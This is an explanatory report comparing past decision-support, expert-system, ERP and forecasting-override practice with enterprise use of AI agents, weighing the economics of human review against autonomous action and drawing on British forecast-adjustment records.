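# What past decision-support adoption predicts about enterprise use of AI agents

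## The question and the systems it compares

Companies have used software to recommend or make business decisions since the 1960s. The early packages forecast sales and controlled stock. Companies later adopted decision support systems for managers, expert systems that apply the rules of human specialists, and company-wide enterprise resource planning (ERP) systems. In the 2020s, firms began to add AI agents, which are AI systems with tools that let them take actions such as running code, changing records or sending messages. Because an agent can place an order as well as recommend one, a firm that installs an agent must decide how much it may do before a person checks its work. Firms faced much the same choice with the older software, and what they did then is some of the best evidence of what they will do with agents.

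In adviser use, a system's output takes effect only after a person has accepted or changed it. For example, a wholesaler is running low on a cleaning product, and its software proposes ordering 400 cases based on past sales. A planner knows that a hotel chain is about to close two sites, so the planner cuts the order to 300 cases and sends it to the supplier.

With exception handling, the software would instead order on its own when demand is steady and the order costs less than, say, $5,000, and pass everything else to the planner. With autonomous use, the output takes effect without anyone's prior approval. For example, an AI agent could read the stock records, email several suppliers for prices, negotiate delivery and place the order, and the planner would learn of it from the accounts.

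The arrangements also fail at different points. An agent's bad order reaches the supplier before anyone has seen it. A planner can stop a bad order, but can also approve it or make a good one worse.

Automatic ordering and exception handling are both older than AI agents. Gorry and Morton (1971), in *A Framework for Management Information Systems*, described a simple stock-control system in which inventory falls below a set reorder point, a formula calculates the quantity to buy, and the computer selects that quantity automatically. *Experience with a Successful System for Forecasting and Inventory Control*, a 1974 article in *Operations Research*, describes a "man-computer partnership" for several branch warehouses. It included exception reports and manual overrides, in which a person changes or rejects what the system recommended. The agent in the example differs from the reorder-point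 system mainly in that it covers more steps and nobody wrote out a procedure for the bargaining.

### Levels of automation

Engineers have a standard scale for this. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people operate underwater vehicles and manipulators remotely, and proposed ten levels from full human control to full computer control. The table paraphrases the levels as Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens restated them in 2000, and shows how each would apply to a purchase order.

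| Level | The computer's part | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | None |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Adviser use |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Adviser use |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Adviser use |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Adviser use |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Autonomous use |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Autonomous use |
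| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Autonomous use |
| 9 | Acts, and itself decides whether to inform the person | Autonomous use |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Autonomous use |

The classification of level 6 is debatable. A planner with an hour to cancel an order has some control, but the order goes through if the planner doesn't respond, and the planner may not have seen it. Level 6 belongs with autonomous use because nothing at that level waits for approval.

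Exception handling has no row in the table because the scale rates one decision at a time. A firm that manages by exception runs its cheap, steady items at level 7 or 8 and its unusual ones at level 4 or 5. The rule that sorts the orders defines the arrangement, and much depends on who wrote that rule and how often anyone revisits it.

The 2000 revision also dropped the idea that a system has a single level of automation. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens split a task into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out, and gave each stage its own level. The wholesaler's software might collect sales data and forecast demand without human help, only suggest a quantity, and then transmit the order automatically once the planner presses a key. One person could correctly call that system "highly automated" and another could correctly call it "fully under human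 control". The choice of action is the stage that matters most for the question here.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of agent autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs everything and the agent helps on request, which is adviser use. An approver hears from the agent only in specified risky situations, which is close to exception handling, and an observer can only watch. Collaborator and consultant fit the older terms less well. A consultant comments on the agent's plan and can ask for changes while the agent does the work. This is adviser use if the result needs the consultant's consent before it takes effect, but not if it takes effect without it. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, traces such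 scales back to Sheridan and Verplank and adopts these five levels.

Similar labels can describe different kinds of AI system. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of competing definitions, includes one scale with a level called "AI as a consultant", where the AI contributes only when a person invokes it, and another with a level called "user as a consultant", where the agent takes the initiative over long stretches of work. A survey respondent who reports using "consultant-level" agents could mean either.

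### The systems

A decision support system (DSS) is software that recommends a decision, which a person may accept, change or ignore. Power's *A Brief History of Decision Support Systems* begins in the mid-1960s. In 1966, Michael Scott Morton had marketing and production managers plan the output of laundry equipment using a light pen and a screen linked to two Univac computers. Power credits the term "decision support system" to a 1971 article by Gorry and Scott Morton in the *Sloan Management Review*; their working paper from that February still used "Management Decision Systems". People soon used the new term loosely. In a field study published in 1980, Steven Alter sorted 56 systems into seven types, from "file drawer" systems that only retrieve data to "suggestion models" that produce a specific decision for a well-understood task. The systems near the suggestion end are the useful precedents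 for AI agents because they give managers a recommendation to follow or override.

In their 1982 working paper *Decision Support Systems*, Ginzberg and Stohr compared half a dozen definitions of the term and proposed reserving it for situations where full automation is "not possible or not desirable". Under that definition, a system that came to run on its own would no longer be a DSS. Counting only DSSs therefore almost guarantees the finding that systems advise people rather than act on their own. A fair comparison also has to include reorder-point programs and other systems that firms stopped thinking of as decision aids.

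A forecasting support system is a DSS that produces statistical forecasts, usually of demand, and lets users change them. The need came with computerised stock control. *Forecasting Sales by Exponentially Weighted Moving Averages*, a 1960 article in *Management Science*, set out a method for forecasting thousands of products quickly and with little computer storage, and by 1962 IBM had a manual for an inventory package, IBM's *IMPACT* (1962). In its simplest form the method corrects the last forecast by a fraction of its error:

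new forecast = *a* × latest sales + (1 − *a*) × previous forecast

If *a* is 0.2, the previous forecast was 100 cases and actual sales were 120, the new forecast is 104. The computer has to store only one number per product. The formula has no information about next week's promotion, which is the usual reason for letting people adjust the result. *The Design Features of Forecasting Support Systems and their Effectiveness* (Fildes, Goodwin and Lawrence, 2003) describes firms that commonly forecast more than 10,000 products, often every week. A forecaster or an account manager settles the final figure, and purchasing, production and logistics staff then plan around it, so the person who changes the forecast often doesn't place the order.

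Expert systems apply rules taken from human specialists to reach a conclusion or recommendation. They attracted wide commercial interest in the early 1980s. *Expert Systems* (Chang, Melamud and Seabrook, 1983), a report for corporate computing managers, described them as programs that reason in a rudimentary way "to offer possible solutions". The best-known business example is R1, later called XCON, which the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation and a group at Carnegie-Mellon University began in 1978. R1 took a customer's order for a VAX computer, worked out which parts were missing or wrong, and drew diagrams of how the 90 or so components fitted together (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986, *Expert Systems*). It used if-then rules, such as one that checks the panel space if the current step is fitting a certain kind of module and certain other conditions hold. Digital's technical editors,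 who had previously configured orders by hand, worked with the result. The term "expert system" describes how a program works and doesn't specify who makes the final decision, and some expert systems left more to people than R1 did. Xerox built Pride to assist designers of the paper paths inside copiers. When Pride could not find an acceptable change to a design that broke a constraint, it asked the engineer for guidance.

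ERP is one company-wide system that records and processes orders, stock, production and accounts. TechTarget's *ERP evolution sees major shifts in holistic view of business* describes a central database with modules for accounting, staff, order management, sales and the supply chain. Rondeau and Litteral's *Evolution of Manufacturing Planning and Control Systems* traces ERP's development in stages from the reorder point through material requirements planning, which works back from a production schedule to the parts it needs. The research firm Gartner coined the name in 1990, according to IEEE's *Enterprise resource planning*, although the German vendor SAP dates from 1972. An ERP system mostly produces records and transactions. When a clerk enters a sale, for example, the system reduces the available stock and creates an invoice. But ERP also has planning modules that propose purchases, which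 staff may release one by one or let the system release, and it can include a forecasting support system. ERP can therefore contain all three arrangements at once.

AI agents are the newest of the systems compared here and the hardest to define. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) notes that there is no agreed definition of an agent and uses the term for an AI system equipped with tools that allow it to take actions. This report does the same. An agent can recommend an action or take it, for example by sending an email or changing a record. How much it does without a person's approval depends largely on its settings. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks the user to approve each action by default, but the user can turn this off. Feng and colleagues argue more generally that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. For example,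 an agent whose only tool is a calculator can run unsupervised, while a far more capable one stops to ask before every step. How firms use agents will therefore depend on more than the quality of the models. In early 2026, Anthropic judged that people were giving agents less autonomy than the models could handle.

### Buying, using and following

"Adoption" can mean that a firm bought a system, that its staff use it, or that they follow its output. A firm can buy a system that its staff don't use, or that they use without following its output, so each meaning needs its own measure. Purchases show up in vendors' sales. Fildes and colleagues put the market for forecasting software in the US and UK at $250 million in 2001. Use shows up in logins and survey answers. Researchers can tell whether staff follow the output only by comparing what the system recommended with what the firm finally did.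 The usual measure is adherence, the share of recommendations that people leave unchanged.

A manufacturer might license a forecasting package for every division and have planners who open it every Monday, go through 1,000 forecasts and change 700. Surveys of purchases and of use would both count this firm as an adopter, although its adherence is 30%. The planners may depend on the package to store sales history, produce a starting figure and pass the final one to the factory, and it does these jobs equally well whether or not they accept its forecasts. Fildes and colleagues visited three British food and drink manufacturers. In one, the account managers had ultimate responsibility for the final forecast, whatever the software produced. In another, staff paid little attention to the model's forecasts for products on promotion. The researchers add that the freedom to intervene makes a package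 more acceptable to its users. If so, easy overrides can raise use and lower adherence at the same time.

Adherence is also an imperfect measure. A planner who changes a recommended 400 cases to 396 is usually counted as overriding the system, even though the change makes no practical difference to the warehouse, so the measure should include the size of changes as well as their number. High adherence is ambiguous because people may accept a recommendation after checking it or without looking at it. When a system acts autonomously, there is no recommendation to follow, and the nearest equivalent measure is how often people stop, reverse or repair what the system did.

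### Two predictions

One prediction is that firms will mostly let agents act alone. Gorry and Morton, borrowing from the economist Herbert Simon, placed decisions on a range from structured to unstructured, and held that a computer could take over much or all of a structured one, such as when to reorder stock. Simon's test was whether someone had worked out a definite procedure for the decision. Without one, he wrote, the decision-maker had to rely on a general capacity for intelligent, adaptive action. Today's agents have a good deal of that capacity, which 1970s software lacked, so the boundary between what firms automate and what they merely support may be about to move a long way. Reviewing agents' work also takes time and money, and the more work they do, the more there is to review.

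The rival prediction is that agents will mostly advise and people will routinely rework what they produce. Peter Keen and Scott Morton argued in 1978 that for many business decisions, a manager's judgement and a model do better together than either does alone. The standard example is the planner who has heard about the hotel closures. Giving agents access to more data would shrink the planner's advantage, though probably not to nothing, since some of what planners know never reaches a database. Firms also want a named person to answer for a large order. Planners may also keep changing figures out of habit or mistrust even when they have nothing to add, in which case better agents would not reduce the rework much.

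The first prediction would be supported only if more than half of agents' consequential actions in ordinary operations took effect without prior approval, and companies kept this arrangement after the first expensive mistakes. The second would be supported if approval steps remained in place long after the trial period and reviewers made material changes to a large share of what agents proposed. Sales of agent software and scores on capability tests are not evidence for or against either prediction.

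An agent may take a hundred small steps to prepare one order, but a planner who ignores them all and signs the order is still practising adviser use, because the approval that matters is the one before the order leaves the firm. Anthropic warns that an agent that looks autonomous in its data may have human review downstream that it cannot observe. In exception handling, orders that go straight through count for the first prediction, and referred orders count for the second if people then rework them. Both groups need to be counted by value as well as by number, because the five orders in a hundred that reach a planner may account for most of the money.

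If managers must approve every order but approve 99% of them unread, the result would count against both sides. The firm would formally be using the agent as an adviser, but the agent would in effect be acting alone, and nobody would be reworking anything.

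## Theory: when a firm gains by letting a machine decide

A manager who approves orders without reading them spends a little time and prevents no errors. Reading each order takes longer, and whether it prevents enough errors to justify that time depends on how often the machine errs, what an error costs and how good the reviewer is. A short inequality relating these factors gives a crude starting point for predicting when a firm should move from adviser use to autonomous use.

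### The review-cost rule

Suppose a machine gets a share *e* of its outputs wrong, and each uncaught error costs the firm *L*. A reviewer catches and fixes a share *d* of the errors. The reviewer also spoils a share *f* of the correct outputs by changing them, and each of these costs the firm *M*. Reviewing one output costs *c*, mostly in wages.

Without a reviewer, the expected loss per output is *eL*. With one, the firm still loses *e*(1 − *d*)*L* on the errors that slip through, loses (1 − *e*)*fM* on spoiled outputs, and pays *c*. Review pays if the second total is smaller than the first, which simplifies to:

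*e·d·L* − (1 − *e*)·*f·M* > *c*

For illustration, let the wholesaler's reviewer catch 60% of bad orders, spoil 4% of good ones at $50 each, and cost $3 per order.

| Error rate | Loss per error | Saved by catching errors | Lost on spoiled orders | Gain before review cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $200 | $6.00 | $1.90 | $4.10 | Keep the reviewer |
| 2% | $200 | $2.40 | $1.96 | $0.44 | Drop the reviewer |
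| 2% | $2,000 | $24.00 | $1.96 | $22.04 | Keep the reviewer |

The break-even error rate is (*c* + *fM*)/(*dL* + *fM*), which is 4.1% when an error costs $200 and 0.42% when it costs $2,000. If the reviewer never spoiled a good order, the break-even rate for a $200 error would be 2.5%. So at that error cost, if the machine's error rate is between 2.5% and 4.1%, the firm gains by letting the machine decide only because a reviewer would spoil some good orders.

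Factories have used a simpler version of the inequality for decades. The statistician W. Edwards Deming argued in *Out of the Crisis* that a firm receiving parts from a supplier should, under certain conditions, inspect either all of them or none. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains this rule for practitioners. With a perfect inspector (*d* = 1, *f* = 0), the inequality reduces to Deming's test of whether the defect rate exceeds the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of letting a bad one through. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar condition for software that reads financial documents, in which review is worthwhile when the machine's error rate exceeds the error rate left after review plus *c/L*. This condition is identical to the inequality if a spoiled output costs as much as a missed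 error.

The rule assumes that the machine does the work. A firm can also have a person do it from scratch, and *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, argues that this is better when checking the machine's output takes nearly as much effort as deciding. Checking fields pulled from a form takes little effort, so a tool that extracts them can be worthwhile even if someone reviews everything.

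A firm also needs to know *e*, and it learns *e* mainly by checking. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 4.1%, it must check 72 orders and find no errors. For the 0.42% threshold, it must check 719. The number required is roughly three divided by the threshold (Lijo 2026, *Counting the Bandages*). A wholesaler might process 719 orders in a week, but a firm that makes five acquisitions a year will never have that many to check. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) accordingly puts the boundary of automation between measurable and unmeasurable work, whereas Gorry and Morton put it between structured and unstructured decisions.

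A firm that follows the rule will therefore start by using the agent as an adviser, even if it will later let the agent decide on its own. Heavy review in an agent's first months is thus weak evidence of how the firm will eventually use it. The firm may also have to restart the count whenever the vendor changes the underlying model.

### More orders per reviewer

So far *d* has been a constant, but a reviewer with more orders to check has less time for each. Lijo borrows a formula from the theory of search in which the chance of finding an error within *V* minutes is 1 − exp(−*V*/*κ*), where *κ* is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. Suppose the reviewer costs $1 a minute, works eight hours, and catches 60% of errors in three minutes. At a 5% error rate and $200 per error, the formula gives:

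| Orders per day | Minutes per order | Errors caught | Gain before review cost | Review cost | Net per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 3 | 60% | $4.10 | $3.00 | +$176 |
| 320 | 1.5 | 37% | $1.78 | $1.50 | +$88 |
| 640 | 0.75 | 20% | $0.15 | $0.75 | −$386 |

At 640 orders a day the firm would do better without the reviewer. It would do better still to have the reviewer check 160 orders properly and let the other 480 through, which brings back the $176. (The table holds the spoilage rate at 4%. A rushed reviewer who simply approves everything also stops spoiling good orders, in which case the firm loses only the wages.)

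Agents make this more pressing because they can raise output without adding reviewers. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that review capacity does not grow just because a fleet of agents produces more code.

Reviewers also decide how carefully to check based on the error rate they expect. In Lijo's model, if a reviewer knows the true error rate and checks optimally, a better machine saves checking time but doesn't reduce the rate at which errors get through, until the machine is good enough to need no checking. A reviewer who thinks the machine is ten times more reliable than it is works faster and lets through up to ten times as many errors. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, find something similar when workers spread their effort over more projects as AI improves. If workers overrate the AI, improving it can lower total performance over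 some range.

Lijo tested the point about belief by having AI reviewers check figures in short financial briefs. When the prompt gave a tenth of the drafter's true error rate, the reviewers checked seven fewer of the nine figures than when it gave the true rate, and they passed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs rather than none. The result is more a check on the theory's logic than evidence about people.

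### Sorting the cases

Deming's all-or-none answer depends on the parts looking alike, but orders differ in how much money is at stake. Suppose the wholesaler places 1,000 orders at a 2% error rate, 900 with $200 at stake and 100 with $2,000. On the earlier figures, reviewing all 1,000 leaves the firm $400 worse off than reviewing none, while reviewing only the 100 large ones leaves it $1,904 better off. This is the basic economic case for exception handling, and it requires only that the firm can tell the two groups apart cheaply.

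Sorting by the machine's confidence works on the same principle. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this on fact-checking, with online participants judging statements true or false. Software decided the statements on which OpenAI's GPT-4o was confident, and people decided the rest. This got 74.9% right, compared with 72.3% when people made every decision with the AI's assessment and 68.9% when they had no AI help. It was also 1.6 percentage points more accurate than full automation, but these figures measure only accuracy, and counting people's time would narrow or reverse that advantage.

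In a later version, the researchers estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol. The best design still sent a substantial share of statements to people, though a much smaller one than with GPT-4o, and it was barely more accurate than full automation. For some tasks, exception handling may therefore be a temporary stage before autonomy.

### What people know and the system doesn't

The planner who has heard about the hotel closures will catch that bad order almost every time. On the other orders, the same planner may have no useful information, and any changes would mostly make them worse. So *d* and *f* depend on what the reviewer knows about each case, and averages over all cases can hide both a large benefit and a large harm.

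The classic evidence that managers know something beyond what a model captures is Blattberg and Hoch's *Database Models and Managerial Intuition* (1990). In five business forecasting situations, combining a simple statistical model with managers' forecasts always beat using either alone. On average, the combination raised R², the share of variation that the forecasts explain, by 0.09, or 16%, over the better of the two. The paper also assessed a rule of thumb that weights the model and the managers equally.

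Averaging a manager's forecast with a model's can reduce error even when the manager is the worse forecaster. If the model's typical error is 10 cases, the manager's is 15, and the errors are unrelated, the average of the two forecasts has a typical error of about 9. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is off by about 11 and the firm should use the model alone. The benefit of averaging therefore depends on how far the manager's errors differ from the model's, and private information is the most obvious reason for them to differ.

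This supports adviser use less than it seems to. In a 50–50 average, the manager forecasts separately and a formula sets the weight. But a planner who overrides a system has usually seen its number first and decides how much weight to give it. People can set that weight badly. Agarwal and colleagues found that participants relied too much on their own information, and that 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true. The models of 1990 were also simple, so managers had more to add.

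### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a manager and a subordinate each try to find out which project is best. A manager who succeeds picks the best one for the firm. For a manager who fails, it is rational to approve whatever the subordinate proposes, because choosing without that knowledge would be worse.

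Say the subordinate finds a project worth proposing 80% of the time. If the manager successfully investigates half the cases, the subordinate's choice goes through 40% of the time. If the manager is busier and successfully investigates only a tenth, it goes through 72% of the time. The manager's formal authority is the same in both cases. An agent in the subordinate's place would gain control in the same way, without anyone deciding to grant it. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) adds that a system that lists the options can gain real authority while managers keep the final sign-off.

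But an AI agent, unlike a subordinate, doesn't work harder when it is less likely to be overruled. Aghion and Tirole found that overloading managers has a benefit, because employees put more effort into finding good projects when their boss is too busy to overrule them. They conclude that a firm should always run with some overload for this reason. A firm that lets an agent decide loses control without getting extra effort in return.

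Their theory also implies that a manager should delegate unimportant decisions first and give urgent ones only a cursory check. An intermediate arrangement, which they call contingent delegation, lets the subordinate act without prior approval and the manager step in afterwards, at a cost. How well this works depends on how easily the firm can undo a mistake. Suppose the wholesaler notices 90% of bad orders within a day and can cancel them for $20 each, while the rest still cost $200. The average loss per error falls from $200 to $38. At a 5% error rate, a reviewer who checks orders beforehand then saves $1.14 per order, less than the $3 cost of the review, even if the reviewer introduces no errors.

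### How the right to decide changes effort

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts this model to a firm choosing whether an employee or an AI should decide. The AI's reliability is the probability that it finds the firm's best option. The employee can also work to find a good option, but prefers one that is slightly worse for the firm. Whichever of them lacks the right to decide serves as the backup.

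When the AI decides, the employee's work matters only if the AI finds nothing, so the employee does less of it and may stop paying attention. The table uses the simplest form of the model. To the firm, its best option is worth 100 and the employee's favourite is worth 80. The employee gets half as much from the firm's best option as from their own favourite.

| AI reliability | Effort if employee decides | Effort if AI decides | Firm's payoff if employee decides | Firm's payoff if AI decides |
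|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100% | n/a | 80 | n/a |
| 60% | 70% | 40% | 74.0 | 72.8 |
| 70% | 65% | 30% | 76.5 | 77.2 |
| 80% | 60% | 20% | 80.0 | 83.2 |

The firm does better to let the employee decide when the AI is 60% reliable, and to let the AI decide when it is 70% reliable. At either level, however, the firm is worse off than it would be without the AI, because the employee puts in less effort and the resulting loss exceeds what the AI contributes. Athey and colleagues conclude that some firms would rationally choose a less reliable AI than they could have.

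That conclusion holds only if people put in much less effort when they see the AI's assessment, and the fact-checking experiment suggests a smaller drop. Showing people the assessment reduced the measures of effort by roughly a tenth, too little to cancel the benefit of the information. But the participants worked short sessions and earned a bonus for every correct answer. Someone who approves orders all year may reduce their effort much more.

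Part of the problem is that paying reviewers for accuracy gets more expensive as the AI improves. Suppose a firm pays its reviewer for each correct order, and careful review takes $3 worth of effort. At a 5% error rate, careful review raises the chance of a correct order by three percentage points, so the firm must pay $100 per correct order to make the effort worthwhile. At a 0.1% error rate it must pay $5,000, and it pays that on nearly every order. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that under pay based only on accuracy, the cost of sustaining any effort grows without limit as the AI improves. A bonus for each error caught would be much cheaper, but it would tempt reviewers to report errors that aren't there. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who described the problem earlier, expect some firms to rely on the AI entirely and others to delay adoption, according to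 Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*.

Reviewers' skill can decline along with their effort. They learn partly from the machine's failures, so a more reliable machine gives them less practice. *The Institutional Window* (2026) estimates that to preserve its doctors' unaided reading skills, a radiology department would need them to read more than 90% of cases without decisive machine input.

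### Blame, jobs, law and correlated errors

The *L* in the rule is the firm's loss, but employees also face losses of their own. A purchasing director who abolishes review of the $200 orders at a 2% error rate saves the firm $2.56 an order, but personally answers for the first embarrassing mistake. Fear of blame should therefore lead managers to keep review steps that cost the firm more than they save. It could also discourage overrides, since a planner who accepts the system's number can blame the system.

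Reviewers also have jobs to protect. One who changes nothing for a year gives the firm a reason to abolish the post, so reviewers have an incentive to make changes that do no good. Workers can instead check too little. In the model in *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026), workers weigh their own effort against their own rewards. Small differences in checking ability can abruptly shift them from checking the AI's work to delegating without checks, even when the firm would want the checks.

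Where the law requires a person to make the decision, the firm cannot drop the reviewer and must choose between a careful review and a quick signature. If a quick signature satisfies the law, the rule still predicts which the firm will choose. Courts may, however, consider who actually made the decision. Aghion and Tirole cite a growing view among legal specialists that liability should reflect real authority, so that a parent company or director who oversees fewer activities bears more liability.

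Correlated errors are the most serious omission for AI agents, because copies of one model can make the same mistake everywhere. At a 2% error rate and $200 per error, the expected loss on 1,000 orders is $4,000. If errors are independent, the firm will get about 20 bad orders. If a single faulty setting makes all the orders wrong or all of them right, the firm has a 2% chance of losing $200,000. The expected loss is the same, but a small firm might not survive losing $200,000 at once.

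Correlated errors don't necessarily strengthen the case for reviewing every order, because a small sample can reveal them. If a whole batch is wrong, a reviewer with a 60% chance of spotting each error has a 99% chance of catching at least one after checking five orders. That costs $15, compared with $3,000 for the whole batch. Checking more orders doesn't help if the reviewer can't see the error, such as a wrong price in the file that both the agent and the reviewer consult.

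Errors can also build on each other, as when an agent orders stock using a forecast that it got wrong the day before. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models harm that grows with the share of actions nobody reviews. In an illustrative case where a typical unreviewed action does about a third as much harm as it costs to review, the optimum is to leave 78% of actions unreviewed. If errors didn't spread, the optimum would be to leave all of them unreviewed.

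### Four predictions

Reviewers should override the system less often as each has more outputs to review. A test of this needs to follow the same reviewers using the same version of the system, because a better system also gets fewer overrides. Rechecking a sample of accepted outputs would help distinguish overload from a better system, since only overload should leave more errors among them. Records of changed forecasts would be a good source of data.

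Autonomy should come first where errors are cheap, reversible and quickly measured. Cheap, reversible errors keep *L* low, and quick measurement lets a firm establish *e* without years of checking. The prediction is wrong if firms instead hand over whatever agents do best, regardless of what a mistake would cost.

Letting people override the system should improve results only where they have information it lacks. Experiments that remove or restrict the right to override can test this directly. This prediction may be too strong, because people can also improve on a system that uses its data poorly. If planners who see only the system's data regularly improve on its results, that would count against the prediction.

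Exception handling should be more common than either extreme, because most firms have cases with different stakes and can easily sort them, at least by order value. This prediction is the most likely to stop holding, because fewer cases will justify a reviewer as error rates fall. A firm that refers only one order in 10,000 is barely using exception handling, so any count of firms that use it should also record the share of cases they refer.

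## Records of forecasts that people changed

Forecasting departments keep records that are useful for testing these predictions. Each month, software forecasts the sales of every product, and planners change some of the forecasts. An override log records the software's forecast, the planner's forecast, and what the firm later sold. Researchers can therefore compare the planner's forecast with the one it replaced, which they can't do for most decisions people make with a computer's help.

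### Scoring an override

Forecast value added is the system's error minus the planner's error, so a positive number means that the planner's change helped. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for a drug-sales forecasting system, uses this convention. Suppose the system forecasts sales of 600 units, a planner raises this to 650, and the firm sells 580. The system was off by 20 units and the planner by 70, so the forecast value added is −50 units.

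A change in the wrong direction, like this one, always makes the forecast worse, and a change in the right direction does too if it overshoots by enough. Raising a forecast from 600 to 650 helps only if the firm sells more than 625, the midpoint. If it sells 620, the value added is −10. A planner who raised and cut forecasts at random would therefore improve fewer than half of them.

Analysts usually divide each error by actual sales so that they can combine products that sell in tens with products that sell in thousands. The planner's error becomes 12.1% and the system's 3.4%. A few very large errors can dominate the mean of these percentages, so the median is also useful. The measure also penalises high forecasts more than low ones, since a forecast of twice the actual sales has an error of 100% and a forecast of half has an error of 50%.

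Firms can score each step of their forecasting process in the same way. *A Critical Evaluation of the Assumptions of Forecast Value Added* (Doherty, 2024) describes the usual sequence: a "naïve" forecast that repeats the last period's sales, then the statistical forecast, then each department's changes. The naïve forecast is the baseline. If the statistical forecast can't beat it, planners who improve on the statistical forecast haven't achieved much.

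### Four British companies

The best-known records of changed forecasts come from four companies in Britain: a national retailer, a food company, the subsidiary of a US drug company, and a maker of own-label cleaning products. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) analysed more than 60,000 of their forecasts. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007), an earlier account for practitioners, reported that the companies adjusted 75% of forecasts on average. The food company adjusted 91% and the retailer about 8%.

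The 75% can't be the share of all 60,000 forecasts, because most of them came from the retailer. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), a working-paper version of the study, covers 66,068 forecasts, of which planners changed 19%. At the three manufacturers, they changed about 70%. So most of the companies changed most of their forecasts, but most forecasts in the full sample went through unchanged. Anyone who cites the study for how often people override software should specify whether they mean the rate at most companies or the share of all forecasts.

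Outside the retailer, the adjustments reduced the mean error by 3.6 percentage points. This average combines two opposite results, as the working paper's figures show:

| Adjustments | Number | Mean error, system | Mean error, adjusted | Median error, system | Median error, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 4,013 | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 3,392 | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
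| Retailer, upward | 3,049 | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, downward | 2,409 | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

The manufacturers' downward changes cut the mean error by 20.3 points and their upward changes raised it by 10.5, which averages out to the 3.6-point gain. Fildes and Goodwin wrote that banning upward changes would have improved accuracy by more than 20 points, but that appears to be the gain on the downward changes alone. Averaged over all the forecasts that the manufacturers' planners adjusted, the gain is about 9 points.

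The planners' changes look better by median error than by mean error. The manufacturers' upward changes slightly reduced the median error, so a minority of very bad increases raised the mean.

The manufacturers' planners were also fairly good at picking which forecasts to change. The software's forecasts had typically been about 10% too low where planners raised them and about 14% too high where planners cut them. After the cuts, the median forecast was about 2% too low, although individual forecasts still missed by much more. After the increases, the median forecast was about 9% too high, because the planners had corrected a real shortfall by roughly twice as much as needed.

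Fildes and colleagues estimated how much of each change the manufacturers should have kept. The best-fitting formula kept 99% of a downward change and 45% of an upward one. They also tried Blattberg and Hoch's method of weighting the model's forecast and the manager's equally, which here halves every change. This made forecasts more accurate when managers had raised them but less accurate when managers had lowered them.

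At the manufacturers, 34% of increases and 28% of cuts moved the forecast in the wrong direction. Of the increases planners made in the month after a wrong-direction change, 43% were wrong as well. This suggests that the errors weren't just a matter of timing. If promotions had simply raised sales a month later than planners expected, planners should rarely have been wrong two months in a row.

Fildes and Goodwin attribute this to optimism, which colleagues in sales and marketing encourage. The logs may exaggerate the contrast between increases and cuts, partly because the percentage measure penalises high forecasts. The logs also record sales rather than demand. If a planner cuts a forecast from 600 to 500 and the factory makes only 500, the firm can't sell more than 500 unless it has spare stock, so the cut will look accurate even if customers wanted more. But neither problem explains why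 a third of the increases went in the wrong direction, so optimism probably explains much of the result.

Larger changes were more reliable. When the researchers divided the manufacturers' changes at the median size, 74% of the larger increases went in the right direction, against 55% of the smaller ones. For cuts, the shares were 79% and 63%. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that planners need some courage to make a large change, so they do it only when they have good information. They say that forecasters made many of the small changes as a "calling card" to show they were still doing their job.

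Forbidding small changes would have saved time, but it would also have raised the manufacturers' mean error. The working paper tested this by removing the smallest half of the adjustments from a later stretch of data. Many of the small cuts had been useful, and the rule left the large, harmful increases in place.

The planners were also adjusting weak software forecasts. Fildes and colleagues found that the companies used methods far from best practice and had not tuned them. At the retailer, the naïve forecast was more accurate than both the software's forecasts and the planners' adjusted ones. Some adjustments in these logs that seem to reflect market knowledge may therefore be corrections of poor statistical forecasts, and planners will have fewer of those to make as software improves.

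### The retailer and the volume prediction

The retailer had four forecasters and more than 26,000 forecasts to make each week. In a 40-hour week, that leaves about 22 seconds per forecast. At an 8% adjustment rate they changed roughly 2,100 a week, so even if they ignored all the others they had less than five minutes for each change. The drug company, whose review meetings took up about 80 staff hours a month, had some 22 minutes for each of the 213 products in the research data and changed 63% of its forecasts. (The researchers left out low-volume products, so the true time per product was shorter.)

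This fits the prediction that reviewers override less when they have more to review. But the support is weak because the firms differed in their products and software as well as their workload. Weekly retail forecasts might need less correction than monthly forecasts of drug sales.

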